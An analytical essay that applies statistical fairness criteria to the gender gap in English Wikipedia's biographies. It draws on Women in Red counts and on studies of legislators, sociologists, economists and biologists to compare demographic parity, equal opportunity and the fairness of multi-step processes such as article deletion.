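On 20 June 2026, English Wikipedia had 2,135,812 biographies, and 435,186 of them (20.38%) were about women. The count comes from WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write articles about women. On 18 April, the group had counted 432,400 out of 2,125,458, or 20.34%.

People who say Wikipedia's biographies have a gender gap usually assume that women's share should be 50%. They are applying demographic parity, with all of humanity as the reference population. *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* (Yunus, Chen and Demartini, 2025) explicitly compares women's 17.13% share of the biographies in its data, which covered only part of English Wikipedia, with their 49.6% share of the world's population.

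The difference looks larger as a ratio of rates. If there are as many women as men, and every biography that is not about a woman is about a man, then a woman is 0.2038 / 0.7962 = 0.26 times as likely as a man to have an article. The second assumption is nearly true. In *We Need a Woman in Music*, Houtti, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found that about 0.08% of Wikipedia biographies were of transgender, non-binary or gender-fluid people.

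### The population behind the percentage

"Humanity" can mean everyone who ever lived or everyone alive now. The first suits the full set of biographies better, since so many of the subjects are dead. Women and men have existed in nearly equal numbers, so the ratio stays at about 0.26. For the living, Women in Red reproduces figures that Andrew Gray published in August 2023, which cover 1.07 million biographies. About 25% are of women, which gives a ratio of 0.33. Women are also about half of living people, so the increase comes entirely from leaving out biographies of the dead, of which roughly 13% were of women.

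Gray also grouped living people by decade of birth. Women's share is 18% for people born in the 1930s and about 25% for every decade from the 1970s on. Excluding athletes, the share rises from 21% for the 1930s to 34% for the 1970s, 43% for the 1980s and 50.5% for the 1990s. Athletes account for 85% of the biographies of people born in the 1990s, and four out of five of them are men.

The figures describe a single moment, so they cannot show whether Wikipedia's apparently equal coverage of young women and young men outside sport reflects a change between generations or an effect of age. People who are famous at 30 are often singers, actors or models, while politicians and professors tend to become famous later. Yunus and colleagues found that women outnumbered men in only three of the occupational classes in their data: beauty queens, models and Playboy Playmates.

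Whether to leave athletes out depends partly on which occupations an encyclopedia ought to cover. Suppose a country has 1,000 professional footballers, 100 of them women, and 1,000 nurses, 900 of them women. Half of the footballers and 1% of the nurses have biographies, and within each occupation the rate is the same for women and men. Then 59 of the 1,000 women have biographies, compared with 451 of the 1,000 men. Demographic parity holds within each occupation, but the overall ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.13. An editor who thinks footballers are more newsworthy than nurses will see nothing unfair in this, while someone who thinks the attention to football reflects what men like to read about will disagree.

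The gap can reverse within a single profession. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar compiled a census of 2,104 women and 3,721 men in the biology departments of America's most research-intensive universities. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reports that the women were significantly less likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography until 2018, but 25% more likely by 2024. Women make up 36% of this population, so a ratio of 1.25 means that they have about 41% of its biographies, which is more than their share of the population but less than half.

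Bayer and Czarking0 also describe a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, in which women had about 1.4 times the odds men had of having a biography on German Wikipedia. The statistical model also included factors such as press coverage and social media activity, so this is not a pure test of demographic parity. The difference came from science and engineering; gender had no effect in other fields.

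Neither result gives a benchmark for other professions or countries. In *The gender gap in science*, Holman, Stuart-Fox and Hauser (2018) estimated the gender of 36 million authors of scientific papers. They expected the gap to last especially long in surgery, computer science, physics and maths. They also found fewer women authors in wealthy countries such as Japan and Germany than in poorer ones.

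A narrow population also hides whatever kept people out of it. The census of biologists, for example, leaves out women who gave up on biology before they became professors.

The complaint should therefore determine the comparison population. If the complaint is that editors overlook women biologists, the right comparison is with biologists. If the complaint is that readers come away thinking men did nearly everything, the comparison has to be much wider, and part of the cause will lie outside Wikipedia.

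### Old articles and new ones

The overall percentage combines the work of today's volunteers with that of people who may have left Wikipedia 15 years ago. Economists would call the existing articles a stock and each year's additions a flow. In 2025, according to Women in Red, the number of biographies grew by 64,114, and women accounted for 18,164 of the increase, or 28.3%. Yet their share of the stock went up only from 20.0% to 20.3%. The reason is simple arithmetic:

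change in share = (articles added ÷ new total) × (women's share of added articles − old share)

For 2025 this is 0.03 × (28.3% − 20.0%), or a quarter of a percentage point. At the same pace, women's share of all biographies would take about 47 years to reach 25%, and it could never exceed 28.3%. If half of all new biographies were about women, their share would reach 25% in about six years and 40% in about 65, but it would never reach 50%. Even if every new biography were about a woman, parity would take almost 20 years.

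The flow is the better measure of what volunteers are doing now. It corresponds to a ratio of 0.40, compared with 0.26 for the stock. Since 2016 the yearly figure has varied between 24% and 30% without a clear trend, and in the first half of 2026 it was 28.5%. Women's share of the stock keeps rising only because their share of the flow is higher, so a new record each year does not mean that editors are paying more attention to women.

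These figures are net of deletions, and Women in Red warns that the counts were probably incomplete until at least 2017. Yunus and colleagues instead sorted articles by the year they were first published. Women's share rose from 7% of articles first published in 2001 to 23% of those first published in 2022, whereas the Women in Red table gives 30% for 2022. The higher figure is probably more accurate, because Yunus and colleagues' dashboard covers only about 740,000 biographies, well under half of the total.

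### Does past injustice justify equal shares?

The usual objection to demographic parity is that people differ in what they achieve. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, offers the reply that individual differences in ability and ambition should cancel out across large groups, so the groups should do equally well on average. If women and men do not, they probably had unequal opportunities earlier. The chapter also discusses Deborah Hellman's idea that a decision can compound an injustice. Suppose a university refused a woman a laboratory in 1920, and she published little as a result. An editor who now rejects an article about her because she published little adds a second disadvantage.

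Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, examine this reasoning more closely. Statistical parity is another name for demographic parity. They distinguish the potential people are born with, the abilities they go on to develop, and the evidence about those abilities that a decision maker sees. "Life's bias" arises when schooling, money or stereotypes lead people with equal potential to develop different abilities. "Measurement bias" arises when the evidence, such as a CV or a test score, misrepresents the abilities. A natural rule would then be to enforce demographic parity if and only if two conditions hold:

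- The groups have equal potential.
- There is measurement bias, or life's bias is unjust.

One proposed rule requires demographic parity if and only if the differences between groups come from unjust life's bias or measurement bias. If women and men have equal potential, this rule would require parity on Wikipedia, because universities created an unjust life's bias by excluding women, and newspapers created measurement bias by ignoring the women who got in. But Hertweck and colleagues reject the rule because they found counterexamples to both the "if" and the "only if".

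Suppose a therapy during pregnancy can prevent a severe disorder in the child but gives the child regular migraines. All groups have the same natural risk, but discrimination has forced one group to live near polluting factories, so its children develop the disorder more often. A perfectly accurate test identifies who needs the therapy. The group near the factories receives it more often, which violates demographic parity, but nobody has reason to want a different decision, because the children who need the therapy get it and the others avoid the migraines.

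The second counterexample involves drones rescuing people from a flood. A drone saves more lives in the crowded city than in the suburbs, so a system that maximises rescues gives people in the city perhaps ten times the chance of survival. One group lives mostly in the suburbs, by preference rather than because of injustice. Hertweck and colleagues argue that fairness still requires more equal chances, because everyone has the same claim to rescue, though they would balance this against the number of lives saved. They concede that this example is less robust than the first.

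Both examples depend on who has a claim to what, not only on how the inequality arose. If a university turned a woman away in 1850 and she never did research as a result, she has a serious complaint against the university. But Wikipedia cannot describe research she never did, and an article about another woman does not compensate her. So past injustice does not by itself show that Wikipedia owes women as a group half of its biographies. It does give editors a strong reason to look for women who did the work and got little credit, because Wikipedia can describe what they did.

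Readers have a different kind of claim, a little like that of the people waiting for drones, although much less is at stake. A girl who looks up the history of science has as much right as a boy to find people like herself in it, whatever caused the gender imbalance. Wikipedia's editors already accept a version of this idea. Houtti and colleagues analysed debates about "Vital articles", which are lists of the subjects that editors think most deserve good articles. Editors argued about both the importance of each subject and the balance of the list as a whole. One preferred the singer Édith Piaf to Michael Jackson partly because the list needed a woman in music.

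An encyclopedia can claim to be balanced without giving women half of its biographies. A reader who wants to know who ruled Europe in 1700 needs the actual rulers, most of whom were men. Parity among biographies from that period would require either omitting many of those rulers or adding women about whom little is known.

### Can an encyclopedia do better than its sources?

In *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, a July 2025 essay in *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, Koren argues that 50% is the wrong target. Koren questions whether 50% is possible or even desirable, since it would seem to require a woman of equal historical importance for every Julius Caesar, Mozart or Thomas Edison, and history was not that fair. Koren suggests that the ideal share of women depends on how strict an encyclopedia is about whom it includes.

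To estimate what share of an encyclopedia's biographies should be about women, Koren counted the women on lists of important subjects, including Wikipedia's Vital articles. Women were 8.2% of the 110 people on a list of 1,000 subjects, 10.2% of the 1,955 people on a list of 10,000, and 16.8% of the 14,645 people on a list of 50,000. An encyclopedia of all 117 billion people who have ever lived would be about half women. Koren interpolated between these values and concluded that women should be the subjects of a little over 25% of the biographies in an encyclopedia with two million of them. By this standard, women are still under-represented on Wikipedia, but much less than a comparison with 50% suggests.

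Koren admits that the exercise is "rather pseudo-scientific", and the estimate is fragile because there are no data between 14,645 people and 117 billion. If the share instead kept rising as fast as it does between the two longest Vital lists, the estimate for two million biographies would be about 33%.

A more basic problem is that the strictness of selection does not determine women's share of biographies. Houtti and colleagues compared Vital articles with other ways to choose the top 50,000 articles. Women were the subjects of 16.5% of the biographies in Vital articles, 32% of those among the most-viewed articles, and 9.6% of those among the articles ranked highest by PageRank, an algorithm that uses the links between articles. The most-viewed list contained about as many biographies as Vital articles did, so the gap between those two comes from different definitions of importance.

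Koren trusts the lists because editors curate them carefully. However, Houtti and colleagues report that most participants did not state their gender, and only 7.1% of those who did were women. Still, some of these editors already argue for including more women for the sake of balance, so a list based purely on importance might include even fewer. Either way, the lists record what a small group of experienced volunteers could agree on, which is weak support for an ideal.

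Welsh Wikipedia shows that parity is possible in a small encyclopedia. Wikimedia UK's *The Welsh Gender Equilibrium* (2016) reports that the edition had 9,312 biographies of women and 8,123 of men in December 2016, after women's share had stood at 32% in June. Under Koren's method, the ideal share of women for an encyclopedia of that size would be about 17%. Koren could reply, perhaps correctly, that the Welsh edition must have passed over more important men, but that argument is about whether parity is desirable rather than possible.

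Published sources set a firmer limit, because Wikipedia's volunteers may not write a biography without them. Almost all biographies of people from before 1900 are of men, which The Signpost (2020) attributes to problems with sources. More recent sources also cover men more than women. *Biographical articles in scientific literature*, a study of scholarly journals from 1945 to 2014, found that women's share of biographical articles rose from under 10% to about 20% around the 1970s and then stopped rising.

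That is almost exactly women's share on Wikipedia today, which seems to support the "mirror effect" hypothesis that Wikipedia reflects inequalities in society. NZ Doctor's *Wikipedia has a huge gender equality problem* describes this hypothesis and adds that the community's decisions also amplify gender bias. The match in the totals is not conclusive, since Wikipedia covers footballers and film stars whom scholarly journals mostly ignore. Women are the subjects of 28% of the biographies that volunteers now add, so the sources evidently contain more women than the older articles suggest.

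The limit is therefore much tighter for some periods than for others. Editors probably cannot reach parity for people from before 1900, but they have already passed it for living biologists at American universities. A single target for the whole encyclopedia does not account for this difference, and Women in Red says it started without a particular percentage in mind.

### Parity without improvement

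Even where parity is achievable, volunteers could reach it in ways that help nobody. Based on the June 2026 count, they could bring women's share to 50% by deleting 1.27 million of the 1.70 million biographies of men, or about three quarters of them. Nobody suggests going that far, but Yunus and colleagues hope that editors who favour deletion will remove articles about the over-represented gender in an occupation, and they mention that the community could decide to stop adding articles about male astronauts. Either measure would improve the percentage without adding any articles about women, and a reader who looked up a new male astronaut might find nothing.

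A rule that doesn't mention gender could have equally perverse effects. If Wikipedia deleted the biographies of all living athletes, women's share of biographies of living people would rise from 25% to about 32%, on Gray's figures, but about 75,000 of the deleted biographies would be of women.

Adding articles is better than deleting them, but in a simple count, a stub (a very short article) counts as much as a thorough biography. One safeguard is to apply the criterion to a stricter outcome as well, such as "featured" status, Wikipedia's highest quality rating. In July 2020, according to Houtti and colleagues, women were the subjects of 18.5% of all biographies but only 15.4% of featured ones. Adding thousands of stubs about women would raise the first figure but not the second.

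Another check is whether people read the articles. A commenter on Wikimedia UK's announcement made a quick count and found that the men's articles on Welsh Wikipedia seemed to get twice as much attention as the women's. Parity looks more substantial for American biologists. Bayer and Czarking0 report that women's biographies tend to be longer than those of men with a similar publication record. After adjusting for seniority, research output and university, they also found no significant difference in how often people viewed or edited the women's and men's biographies.

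## What would equal opportunity mean for who gets an article?

For Wikipedia biographies, equal opportunity means that notable women have articles at the same rate as notable men. Suppose 1,000 men and 200 women are notable, and 80% of each group have articles. Wikipedia would then meet the criterion, even though only one biography in six is about a woman. People who use this criterion take the notability rule as given and check whether Wikipedia applies it evenly.

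This check requires a list of notable people that includes those without articles. *Who Counts as a Notable Sociologist on Wikipedia?* (Adams et al., 2019) cites an estimate that Wikipedia lacks articles on at least 70,000 notable women, but that figure is not evidence of unequal treatment without a count of the missing men. Researchers have compiled their lists in very different ways, and their results conflict.

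### State legislators

Damadi chose members of American state legislatures, whom Wikipedia's guidelines treat as notable because of their office, so Y = 1 for everyone in the data. Of the 2,001 women, 1,774 had articles (88.7%), as did 3,685 of the 4,087 men (90.2%). About 30 more women would have had articles if their rate had matched the men's. The p-value was 0.077, which means that if women and men had the same chance of an article, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. This is weak evidence of bias, and the bias is small if it exists. The gap looks somewhat larger in terms of omissions, since women were 15% more likely than men to lack an article.

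When everyone in the population is notable, equal opportunity and demographic parity are the same condition, because "notable women" means all the women. Equalized odds adds no further requirement, since nobody lacks notability, and predictive parity holds automatically, since every article is about somebody notable.

This makes the legislators easy to analyse, but women held only a third of the seats, and comparing only the winners leaves out whatever kept other women from winning.

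### Published lists of notable people

In 2011, Joseph Reagle and Lauren Rhue looked in Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for people from existing lists, such as *The Atlantic*'s 100 most influential figures in American history. According to Adams et al., the odds of being omitted from Wikipedia (the chance of being omitted divided by the chance of being included) were 2.5 times as high for notable women as for notable men. For *Britannica* the ratio was 1.5.

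How much a ratio of 2.5 affects coverage depends on how rare omissions are. If Wikipedia lacked articles on 4% of the men, it would lack them on about 9% of the women, so it would still cover 96% of the men and 91% of the women. This may be why *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues, 2016) describes the same study as finding no gender difference in Wikipedia's coverage, but disproportionately many women among its missing articles compared with *Britannica*'s. Damadi writes that notable men were at least twice as likely as notable women to have an article, which would follow from the ratio only if Wikipedia lacked most of the people on the lists.

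*It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (Wagner, Garcia and colleagues, 2015) checked three larger collections of people against six language editions in November 2014. About 120,000 people came from Freebase, a public database, and 11,340 from Pantheon, a project on historical fame. The book *Human Accomplishment* supplied 4,002 people who were eminent in the arts and sciences before 1950. In most editions, women from these collections were slightly more likely than men to have articles, but the differences were not statistically significant.

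Two of the collections are poor benchmarks. Freebase drew partly on Wikipedia, and Pantheon included only people who had articles in more than 25 language editions. A woman whom Wikipedia had ignored could not be in Pantheon, so comparing Wikipedia with Pantheon could hardly reveal her absence. The book avoids this problem, but only 88 of its people are women. If a woman had to be exceptional to get into it while a man only had to be distinguished, equal coverage on Wikipedia could conceal a higher bar for women. Wagner and colleagues used several collections, hoping their biases would differ, and showed that few names appeared in more than one. However, collections can share a bias without sharing names, and the 2016 paper concedes that equal coverage of such lists does not rule out discrimination.

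### Professors

Academics make a better test because a researcher can list everyone employed in a field, whether or not anybody has written about them. Adams et al. listed 2,978 people in the sociology departments of American research universities in 2014 and looked for them on Wikipedia in October 2016. They found articles for 16% of the men and 7% of the women.

The men were more senior and more often cited, so this gap does not yet show a failure of equal opportunity. The main stand-in for notability was the h-index. A scholar with an h-index of 10 has ten publications with at least ten citations each. The average was 20.5 for men and 14.4 for women. After adjusting for h-index, academic rank, year of doctorate and department standing, Adams et al. estimated that women's odds of having an article were 25% lower than men's, compared with about 60% lower before the adjustment. The 95% confidence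 interval runs from 44% lower to 1% lower, so the adjusted gap might be large or almost nothing. Damadi reports that men of similar notability were at least twice as likely to have an article, but this is the gap before adjustment.

Wikipedia editors disputed the result in the comments on a review by Huq, Shaw and colleagues (2019), in *Special issue on gender gap and gender bias research*. One commenter, Haukur, objected that a long career does not make anyone notable. Shaw defended using several measures together and pointed out that they included the h-index, which was the measure most closely related to having an article. Haukur later argued that a perfectly fair selection by h-index alone would have produced a higher proportion of white men than Wikipedia had.

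Haukur's arithmetic seems to be right, but it does not refute the study. White men were 233 of the 303 sociologists in the top tenth by h-index (77%), but about two thirds of the sociologists with articles. Yet in every tenth of the ranking, white men were more likely to have an article than everyone else was, by 54% to 43% in the top tenth and 6% to 3% in the bottom tenth. Within a single tenth, the difference was usually too small to be statistically significant. Both things can be true because Wikipedia lacks articles on nearly half of the most cited white men and has articles on some people with few citations, among whom women and non-white scholars are more common. Equal opportunity concerns people with the same claim to an article, so the comparison within each tenth is the relevant one.

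The year of the doctorate made no significant difference once the analysis included academic rank, which weakens the objection about career length. Another commenter raised the more serious objection that some sociologists may be notable because of press coverage or popular books, which the h-index does not capture well. If men have more of these, part of the remaining gap reflects notability that the study did not measure.

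Venus (2024) had richer data in *The representation of female economists on Wikipedia*, covering more than 32,000 economists between 2001 and 2019. Women were 53% less likely than men to have an article. Adjusting for publications, citations, editorial posts, fellowships and prizes reduced the gap to 16%, and also adjusting for years since first publication reduced it to 9%. Some economists are famous as politicians instead, but the results barely changed when Venus treated them as having no articles.

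The 9% is an average over a period in which the gap disappeared. Women were less likely than comparable men to have an article until 2016. There was no clear difference in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 women were more likely to have one. Using less detailed evidence of notability, Venus also found large differences between disciplines. Over the whole period, women in psychology were 31% less likely than comparable men to have an article, while women in mathematics were 72% more likely.

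By 2024, women in the census of American biologists were also more likely than men to have an article. *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 197 of the women (9.4%) and 278 of the men (7.5%) had one, so the women's rate was 25% higher. These rates cover all biologists, notable or not. Adjusting for seniority shrank the gap in sociology, but a similar comparison enlarges it in biology, because women are concentrated in the junior ranks, where hardly anybody has an article. Among full professors, WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have...* gives rates of 19.4% for women and 12.7% for men, a difference of 53%.

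The researchers also divided the biologists into 13 groups by h-index. Dolan reports that women and men were equally likely to have an article in the lowest-scoring groups, but that women were more likely to have one in each of the nine higher groups. If a high h-index is a reasonable sign of notability, equal opportunity fails here, in women's favour.

### Why the results differ

| Population | Articles checked | Evidence of notability | Women compared with men |
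|---|---|---|---|
| People on published lists | By 2011 | Place on a list | 2.5 times the odds of omission |
| People in three large collections | 2014 | Place in a collection | No significant difference |
| American sociologists | 2016 | h-index, rank, department | 25% lower odds of an article |
| Economists | 2001–2019 | Publications, citations, posts, prizes | 9% less likely on average, but more likely in 2019 |
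| American biologists | 2024 | h-index | Equally likely at low scores, more likely at higher ones |
| American state legislators | By 2025 | Elected office | 88.7% have articles, against 90.2% of men |

Dates explain much of the difference between these findings. The gap shifted from against women to in their favour in the late 2010s for economists and between 2018 and 2022 for biologists. The sociologists' articles date from October 2016, when female economists were also still behind, so the finding about sociologists may no longer hold.

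But dates don't explain why psychology and mathematics differed so much over the same years. A study of the chief executives of America's 1,000 largest companies, whose abstract Huq and colleagues quote, found as early as 2016 that Wikipedia's selection favoured women. The population matters, partly because volunteers have more discretion over some groups than others. Nine out of ten state legislators have an article, so editors are evidently working through complete lists and have little room to prefer one person to another. Fewer than one in ten biologists has an article, and which ones do depends on which editors happen to take an interest.

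A few dozen articles can then reverse the result. Bayer and Czarking0 report that editors affiliated with Women in Red created 78 of the 163 articles on women biologists that date from 2015 or later. Without those 78, 5.7% of the women would have an article, compared with 7.5% of the men, though other editors would probably have written some of them eventually. Venus attributes around 40% of the articles on women economists to editors in similar groups. Other editors favoured men in the 2000s but have favoured neither gender since 2011.

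Equal opportunity counts a gap in either direction as unfair, so by this criterion Wikipedia is now unfair to male biologists, though few people would say so. The volunteers who wrote the extra articles took nothing away from men, and they were responding to years in which women had been behind. These are good reasons not to object, but they aren't part of the criterion. Anyone who considers the lower rate for women sociologists unfair simply because the rates differ has to say the same about the lower rate for male biologists.

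### Do averages reveal the bar?

Wagner and colleagues (2016) instead compared only people who already had articles, and measured notability by the number of language editions with an article about the person. Among 590,741 people, women had articles in 13% more editions than men of the same profession and decade of birth. Similarly, in a sample of about 5,000 people, the average woman was searched for on Google often enough to register in 1.9 countries, compared with 1.5 for the average man.

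Wagner and colleagues interpret this as a "glass ceiling", an invisible barrier that only the more notable women get past. They restrict the claim to people born since 1900, because among those born earlier the women were slightly less notable than the men. They do not claim to know the cause. Editors may favour people like themselves, men may be more likely to write articles about themselves, or the published sources may neglect less famous women.

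Economists call this kind of comparison an outcome test. It is closer to predictive parity than to equal opportunity, because it covers only people who have articles. As with repayment rates at a bank, the averages can misrepresent the standard the decision makers applied.

Suppose a person's notability is the number of good independent sources about them, and the rule requires at least five for an article. Everyone in the table below meets this rule and so merits an article.

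| | People with 6 sources | With 12 | With 30 | Sources editors demand | Average for those with articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, same bar | 80 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Women, same bar | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 13.5 |
| Men, different bars | 40 | 20 | 40 | 5 | 16.8 |
| Women, different bars | 20 | 18 | 2 | 10 | 13.8 |

If editors apply the same bar to men and women, everybody in the table gets an article and equal opportunity holds. The women still have a higher average, because a smaller share of them are barely notable, so an outcome test would wrongly suggest that editors demand more of women. If editors do set a higher bar for women, half of the notable women have no article. But the men include many very famous people, so the women with articles have a lower average, and the test would suggest discrimination against men.

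Something like this occurs in the data on sociologists. When Adams et al. compared women and men with similar records, they found that women faced a higher bar. Yet among sociologists with articles, the median h-index was 27 for men and 22 for women, which taken alone would suggest the opposite. Men had higher scores throughout the discipline, so men with articles would probably have had higher scores even if editors had applied the same bar to everyone.

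The study of biologists also contains an outcome test, in which the men with articles had more publications and citations than the women with articles. According to the study, as quoted by Bayer and Czarking0, this suggests that men need a larger research output to get an article. The averages alone would not justify that conclusion. The comparison within h-index groups supports it much better because it includes biologists without articles.

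Wagner and colleagues have somewhat stronger evidence from "local heroes", people with an article in only one language. For people born since 1900, there were 5.6 men for every woman among local heroes, compared with 4.9 overall. Local heroes are more likely than global celebrities to be near the bar for getting an article, so a higher bar for women would produce a shortage of women among them. But the shortage could also arise if some activity, such as lower-league football, made many men and few women slightly famous.

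### Articles about people who are not notable

Suppose every notable person has an article, and editors also accept dozens of articles about men who are not notable but none about women who are not notable. Equal opportunity holds, even though the editors have applied the notability rule unevenly. Equalized odds also requires that women and men who are not notable have articles at the same rate.

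The rate is hard to measure for the whole population, because very few people are notable or have an article, but it is easier to measure within a profession. In the second-lowest tenth of sociologists by h-index, 12% of white men had articles, compared with 4% of everyone else. If a low h-index meant that a sociologist was not notable, this would be a clear failure of equalized odds. But some of these sociologists may have qualified through their books or press coverage. Among biologists with the lowest h-indexes, there was no gender difference in who had articles.

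Autobiography could cause such a failure. Venus reasoned that people who join Wikipedia to promote themselves would usually create one article and stop. Among editors who wrote about economists, those who created more than one article wrote about women more often, by five percentage points after adjusting for the year. Venus calls this tentative evidence that men promote themselves more, because the data do not show whether any editor wrote about himself.

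An article about an economist who isn't notable takes nothing from a notable woman. Deleting such articles would be the simplest way to satisfy equalized odds, but it would help women only indirectly, by making an article a better sign of distinction. Women have a weaker complaint about these articles than a notable woman has about not having one. But if editors notice when a woman is too obscure for an article and overlook it when a man is, they are still applying a double standard that equal opportunity alone would not reveal.

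### Bias in the notability standard

Donna Strickland had no Wikipedia article when she won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2018. According to Dolan, an editor had earlier decided that her work did not meet the notability criteria. The editor may have misapplied the criteria, and equal opportunity can reveal that kind of error. But if the editor applied them correctly, Y was 0, and a study that used Wikipedia's own standard would count the missing article as a correct decision, even if the criteria were at fault for excluding her.

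Wikipedia has special criteria for academics, which its editors call the "professor test". Scholars can pass by having a significant impact on their field, belonging to a highly selective scholarly society, or holding the highest post at a major university. Adams et al. point out that some of these societies overwhelmingly elect white men, and that women are underrepresented among university presidents. Editors who follow the criteria scrupulously will therefore reproduce other institutions' preferences when they decide who gets an article.

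About half of the debates over deleting academics' articles mention citations or the h-index. Although citations look more neutral, Adams et al. cite research which found that women and scholars of colour receive fewer of them partly because of how colleagues perceive their identity. WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Publish Less and Are Cited Fewer Times* (2026) describes a study of the same 5,825 biologists, in which women published fewer papers a year than men and published more often in less prominent journals. Women also received fewer citations after the researchers adjusted for their smaller number of publications.

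Suppose the same body of work earns a man an h-index of 20 and a woman 16, because colleagues are slower to cite her. If editors write about everyone with an h-index of 20 or more, equal opportunity holds when the h-index is the measure of merit, but a woman has to accomplish more than a man to qualify. A researcher who compares women and men with equal scores is comparing the women with less accomplished men. If citations are biased in this way, the study of sociologists understated the bias against women, and the study of biologists overstated the advantage women now have.

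Women academics also publish less. Dolan notes that they typically have heavier teaching loads and fewer research resources, but Wikipedia cannot make up for papers they had no time to write. Under-citation gives editors a much better reason to distrust the measure, because it misrepresents work that does exist.

It is also unclear how much weight editors give academic achievement. In the survey of German professors that Bayer and Czarking0 describe, neither the number of published articles nor the number of awards predicted whether a professor had a Wikipedia biography. Press articles, social media activity and professional networking each had a small positive effect. If these results hold elsewhere, using publications as the reference truth tests Wikipedia against a standard its editors do not apply.

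Another problem with press coverage is that Wikipedia influences it. Venus studied economists who already had an English article, using the arrival of a tool that made it easier to translate articles into other languages. A Wikipedia page increased a researcher's news mentions by about two a year. Suppose a man and a woman are equally accomplished economists with the same amount of coverage, but only the man has a page. After five years, he might have ten more mentions. A researcher who then judged notability by press coverage might classify only the man as notable, in which case the woman's missing page would no longer count as an error.

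Damadi concludes that if the standard is biased, the criteria for notability would have to change until women and men met them at equal rates. Equal opportunity and demographic parity would then coincide. Wagner and colleagues (2016) suggest a more limited change, relaxing the guidelines for women of local importance about whom sources are hard to find. They acknowledge that this could lead to original research, which Wikipedia forbids. Adams et al. explain that, because of this ban, editors may not assess a scholar's publications themselves and must rely on what others have written about them. A neglected scholar therefore cannot qualify for an article through her own work alone.

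Editors could instead look for sources they have overlooked. Michelle Moravec, a historian, blames Wikipedia's gender imbalance partly on the requirement for "significant coverage" in published sources. Smithsonian Magazine describes prosopographies as a possible remedy. These are largely forgotten collections of short biographies of prominent women and men, many of them from the nineteenth century. Their compilers had preferences too, but the books cover women whom later reference works left out, so editors could write about some of these women without changing the coverage requirement.

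## Can separate steps be fair and the whole unfair?

A notable woman may have no Wikipedia article because nobody wrote one, or because editors deleted the one she had. If an analyst only compares how many notable women and men have articles, both cases are counted together. The analyst can separate them by applying equal opportunity to each step: writing, nomination for deletion, and the discussion that follows. The result for one step can differ greatly from the result for the whole process.

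### One gap, three steps

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are notable.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers write an article | 600 (60% of notable people) | 500 (50%) |
| An editor nominates it for deletion | 30 (5% of articles) | 40 (8%) |
| The discussion ends in deletion | 15 (50% of nominations) | 20 (50%) |
| People who still have an article | 585 (58.5%) | 480 (48%) |

The discussions satisfy equal opportunity, since nominated women and men have the same chance of keeping their articles. A researcher who studied only the discussions would find no difference, yet women end up 10.5 percentage points behind. The final share comes from all three rates:

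share with an article = creation rate × (1 − nomination rate × deletion rate)

An analyst can measure how much each step contributes by giving women the men's rate at that step and leaving the other steps unchanged. With the men's creation rate, 57.6% of the women would have articles, a gain of 9.6 points. With the men's nomination rate, 48.75% would, a gain of only 0.75 points. The two gains add up to 10.35 points, which is 0.15 less than the gap, because a lower nomination rate saves more articles when there are more articles to save. That remainder depends on both steps, but however the analyst divides it between them, the writing step causes more than nine tenths of the gap.

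The discussions still contribute to the gap, even though their rates are equal. Everyone in the example is notable, so every deletion is a mistake, and the extra nominations of articles about women widen the gap only because some discussions end in such mistakes. If every discussion of a notable person's article ended in keeping it, the gap would shrink to the ten points that arise when articles are written.

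Discussions could also compensate for the nominations. If they deleted 31.25% of the nominated articles about women instead of 50%, women and men would each lose 2.5% of their articles. Someone who looked only at the discussions would then think they favoured women. But no deletion rate could close the whole gap, because only 500 of the women ever had an article.

### How fair parts combine

Two of the three steps in the example are unequal, so an unequal result is expected. It is less clear whether a process can be unfair when every step is fair. Bower, Strauss and colleagues studied this in *Fair Pipelines* (2017) for processes such as hiring, where only applicants who pass one stage reach the next. They proved that under certain conditions the ratios between groups' pass rates multiply across stages, so if every stage is equal, the whole process is too. For example, if qualified people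 from a minority pass the first stage at 1.2 times the majority's rate and the second at 0.9 times, they pass both at 1.08 times the majority's rate.

In theory, a correction also works equally well at either stage. Bower and colleagues imagine 90 applicants from a majority and ten from a minority, of whom a company interviews 20 and hires two. If the company treats the groups alike, it will hire 0.2 people from the minority on average. Tripling the minority's relative chance of an interview raises that average to 0.5, and so does tripling its relative chance of being hired after an interview. But a late correction can only help people who are still in the process. If the company interviewed only one or two people from the minority, even hiring all of them might not make up for the unfairness of the first stage.

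The theorem's main condition is that both stages use the same standard of merit. Bower and colleagues admit that the stages often don't. An applicant who could do the job well may have a poor CV because nobody taught her how to write one, and the person choosing interviewees sees only the CV.

Wikipedia's draft reviewers are in a similar position, since they judge a draft's references and may know little else about its subject. Suppose they accept 90% of well-referenced drafts and 10% of poorly referenced ones, regardless of the subject's gender. Measured against reference quality, their decisions satisfy equalized odds. But if 80% of the drafts about notable men are well referenced and only 60% of those about notable women are, reviewers will accept 74% of the drafts about notable men and 58% of those about notable women, even though gender played no part in their decisions.

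In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) found other ways that fair parts can form an unfair system. Most of their results concern individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly, but they extend them to group criteria. In one example, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of acceptance, while half of group A has a 100% chance and the other half has a 50% chance, so both groups average 75%. But if everyone applies twice and needs only one acceptance, 93.75% of group B succeeds, compared with 87.5% of group A.

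The effect reverses for an article that has to survive two deletion discussions. If every article in group B has a 75% chance of surviving each discussion, 56.25% survive both. In group A, where half of the articles are safe and half have a 50% chance each time, 62.5% survive both. Someone who studied only the first discussion would find equal survival rates. By the second, most of the remaining articles in group A are safe, so the group's average chance of survival has gone up although the editors' behaviour has not changed. This matters on Wikipedia because editors can nominate the same article repeatedly.

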